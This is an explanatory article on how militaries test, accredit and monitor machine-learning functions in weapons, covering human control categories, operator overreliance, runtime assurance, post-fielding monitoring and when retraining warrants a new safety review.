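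The organisation of testing is also changing. In September 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command. The office in charge is to develop a way of buying unmanned systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, the realistic trials that normally precede fielding. This may lead to better trials, because the testers would know how the weapons will be used, but the command would also be judging the readiness of weapons it wants soon.

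### Lowering the function's autonomy

When nobody can produce enough evidence about a learned function, the main fallback is to give it less control. Nagy and Miller reason that a function with human involvement is less critical and so does not need the code analysis that a learned function cannot usefully pass. Under the safety standard, reducing control avoids that analysis for a catastrophic hazard only if the design reaches control category 3, which moves the criticality index from 1 to 2.

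Nagy and Miller use *interdependence analysis* to find places for people in the design. Analysts list the tasks and use colours to rate the machine, and each person or device that could help it, on how well they can do each task. The analysts then ask whether a person can observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it to do something else. Tasks that only one performer can do stand out as single points of failure.

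In the sandbox, the user's screen offers seven ways to reduce the robots' autonomy, including options to take manual control, cancel a delivery, abort the operation and check the recipient by eye. Most of these let the user step in after a robot has started to act but don't require the robot to wait for approval, so the index would probably stay at 1. One option, changing the success threshold, could add risk because a user in a hurry might lower it.

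The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In existing practice, as the doctrine describes it, a human initiates the action. If a weapon with a catastrophic hazard moved from human approval to human monitoring, its index would return to 1 and the code analysis would be required again. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

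Even real approval may add little safety if operators trust the machine too much. Nagy and Miller list overreliance among the ways such systems fail. Suppose a recogniser proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A careful operator who rejects 90% of the wrong ones lets ten through. After months of mostly correct proposals, the same operator might reject only 20% and let 80 through. The design's control category would be the same in both cases, because it depends on the operator's role, not on how well the operator performs it. An operator who sees only the blurred picture that misled the recogniser may do no better than the machine.

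Testers can measure how often operators catch wrong proposals by planting some in an exercise run at a realistic pace. If operators reject all of 60 planted errors, the 3/*p* rule gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20 errors of that kind. The operators must not know how many errors to expect, or they will look harder than they would at sea. The Department of Defense notes that there are measures of an individual's trust and bias towards automation, but that measures of how well a person and a machine work together are still incomplete.

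When there is no time for human approval, as with a missile in its last seconds of flight, engineers can use an automatic check. In a design called *runtime assurance*, a monitor tracks the learned function and switches to a simpler, more dependable one if it detects signs that the result may be unreliable. Those signs might include an input unlike anything in the training set, or an output that changes sharply when the input changes slightly.

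For the missile launcher, the check could be a map of churches and hospitals and a rule, in ordinary code, against striking any of them. Suppose the recogniser picks a church or hospital as a target in one mission in 100, and the map omits one in 20 of these buildings. If the two errors are independent, the weapon will strike a church or hospital in one mission in 2,000. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole weapon would take about 6,000 faultless trials, while testing the parts separately would take about 300 for the recogniser and 60 for the map.

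The reduction in testing depends on the errors being independent, which they may not be. If jamming shifts the weapon's estimate of its position, the weapon may fly to the wrong district, where the recogniser has to classify unfamiliar buildings and the map check uses the wrong location. Testers therefore still need some trials of the whole system under jamming. They also have to confirm that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch to the simpler function works, and that the simpler function is good enough. The map also has a military disadvantage, because an enemy who knows the rule can park a launcher beside a hospital.

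### Monitoring after fielding

A function that passes every review may become less reliable as the world changes. The Department of Defense advises comparing recent inputs with the training, validation and test data, and checking the function's performance on updated data. These checks require equipment that records the function's inputs and outputs. Since no single mission needs those recordings, designers may leave the equipment out to save space or power unless testers ask for it early.

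Changes in the ship's own systems can have the same effect as changes at sea. In Nagy's example, an undocumented change to a software interface causes the model to treat part of its input as missing. A function trained to handle missing data might switch to its backup attributes and continue less accurately without alerting the crew. An automatic count of how often each attribute is missing would reveal the problem quickly.

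Monitoring works well for a mine detector, which surveys the seabed repeatedly and returns with its recordings. A missile may spend years in storage and then be used once, and the recordings that would explain a failure may be lost with it. For such weapons, a navy has to monitor the conditions of use instead. It can carry the seeker on an aircraft during exercises without launching the missile, and compare new intelligence about an enemy's ships and decoys with the training set.

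### When a changed dataset should trigger a new review

The department's autonomous-weapon policy provides for changes to fielded systems. According to the guidebook, a programme must demonstrate before fielding that it can reprogramme the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Correcting a learned function will often mean retraining it on new data, which produces a new function. Accreditation therefore includes judging which revised models need fresh validation.

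Much can depend on that judgement under a recent policy on counter-drone weapons. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a government release reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memorandum requiring approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. The services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". The memorandum is apparently the guidance for which Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

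The rule is sensible for a gun that has not changed, but for a learned function it depends on what counts as the configuration. Retraining can change the stored numbers without changing any code or hardware, so a record that lists only hardware and code would not show the change. The configuration record should therefore identify the exact training set and the trained numbers. Nagy recommends version control for both data and models, which would also let a crew return to an earlier version if a new one did not work properly.

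The release does not define a material change. A workable scheme could match the response to what has changed:

| Change | Response before use |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the same data | Repeat the tests of the finished function |
| Corrected labels, or more examples of familiar conditions | Check the changed data, then repeat the tests, including those for older conditions |
| A new target type, sensor or simulator | Also validate the whole dataset again and revise the hazard analysis |
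| The same function in a new sea area or mission | Validate the data against the new conditions and test the function there |
| The same function after an enemy changes its tactics | Restrict its use until developers have done the same |

In the last two cases nobody has altered the weapon, so a rule that applies only when the system changes would not cover them. The memorandum's reference to the same use covers a new mission but does not clearly cover a new enemy tactic.

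Much of this work can be automated. A computer can run a retrained function on thousands of stored examples in hours, and the board could approve the tests and pass marks in advance. But developers who see the failures after every update will correct them one by one, and the stored examples will gradually become training data. A trustworthy result then requires examples that no developer has seen. At 40 usable sonar images per day at sea, collecting 3,000 new ones would take 75 days, even if every image counted as an independent trial. By contrast, the Navy can reportedly retrain a mine detector in less than a week under Project AMMO.
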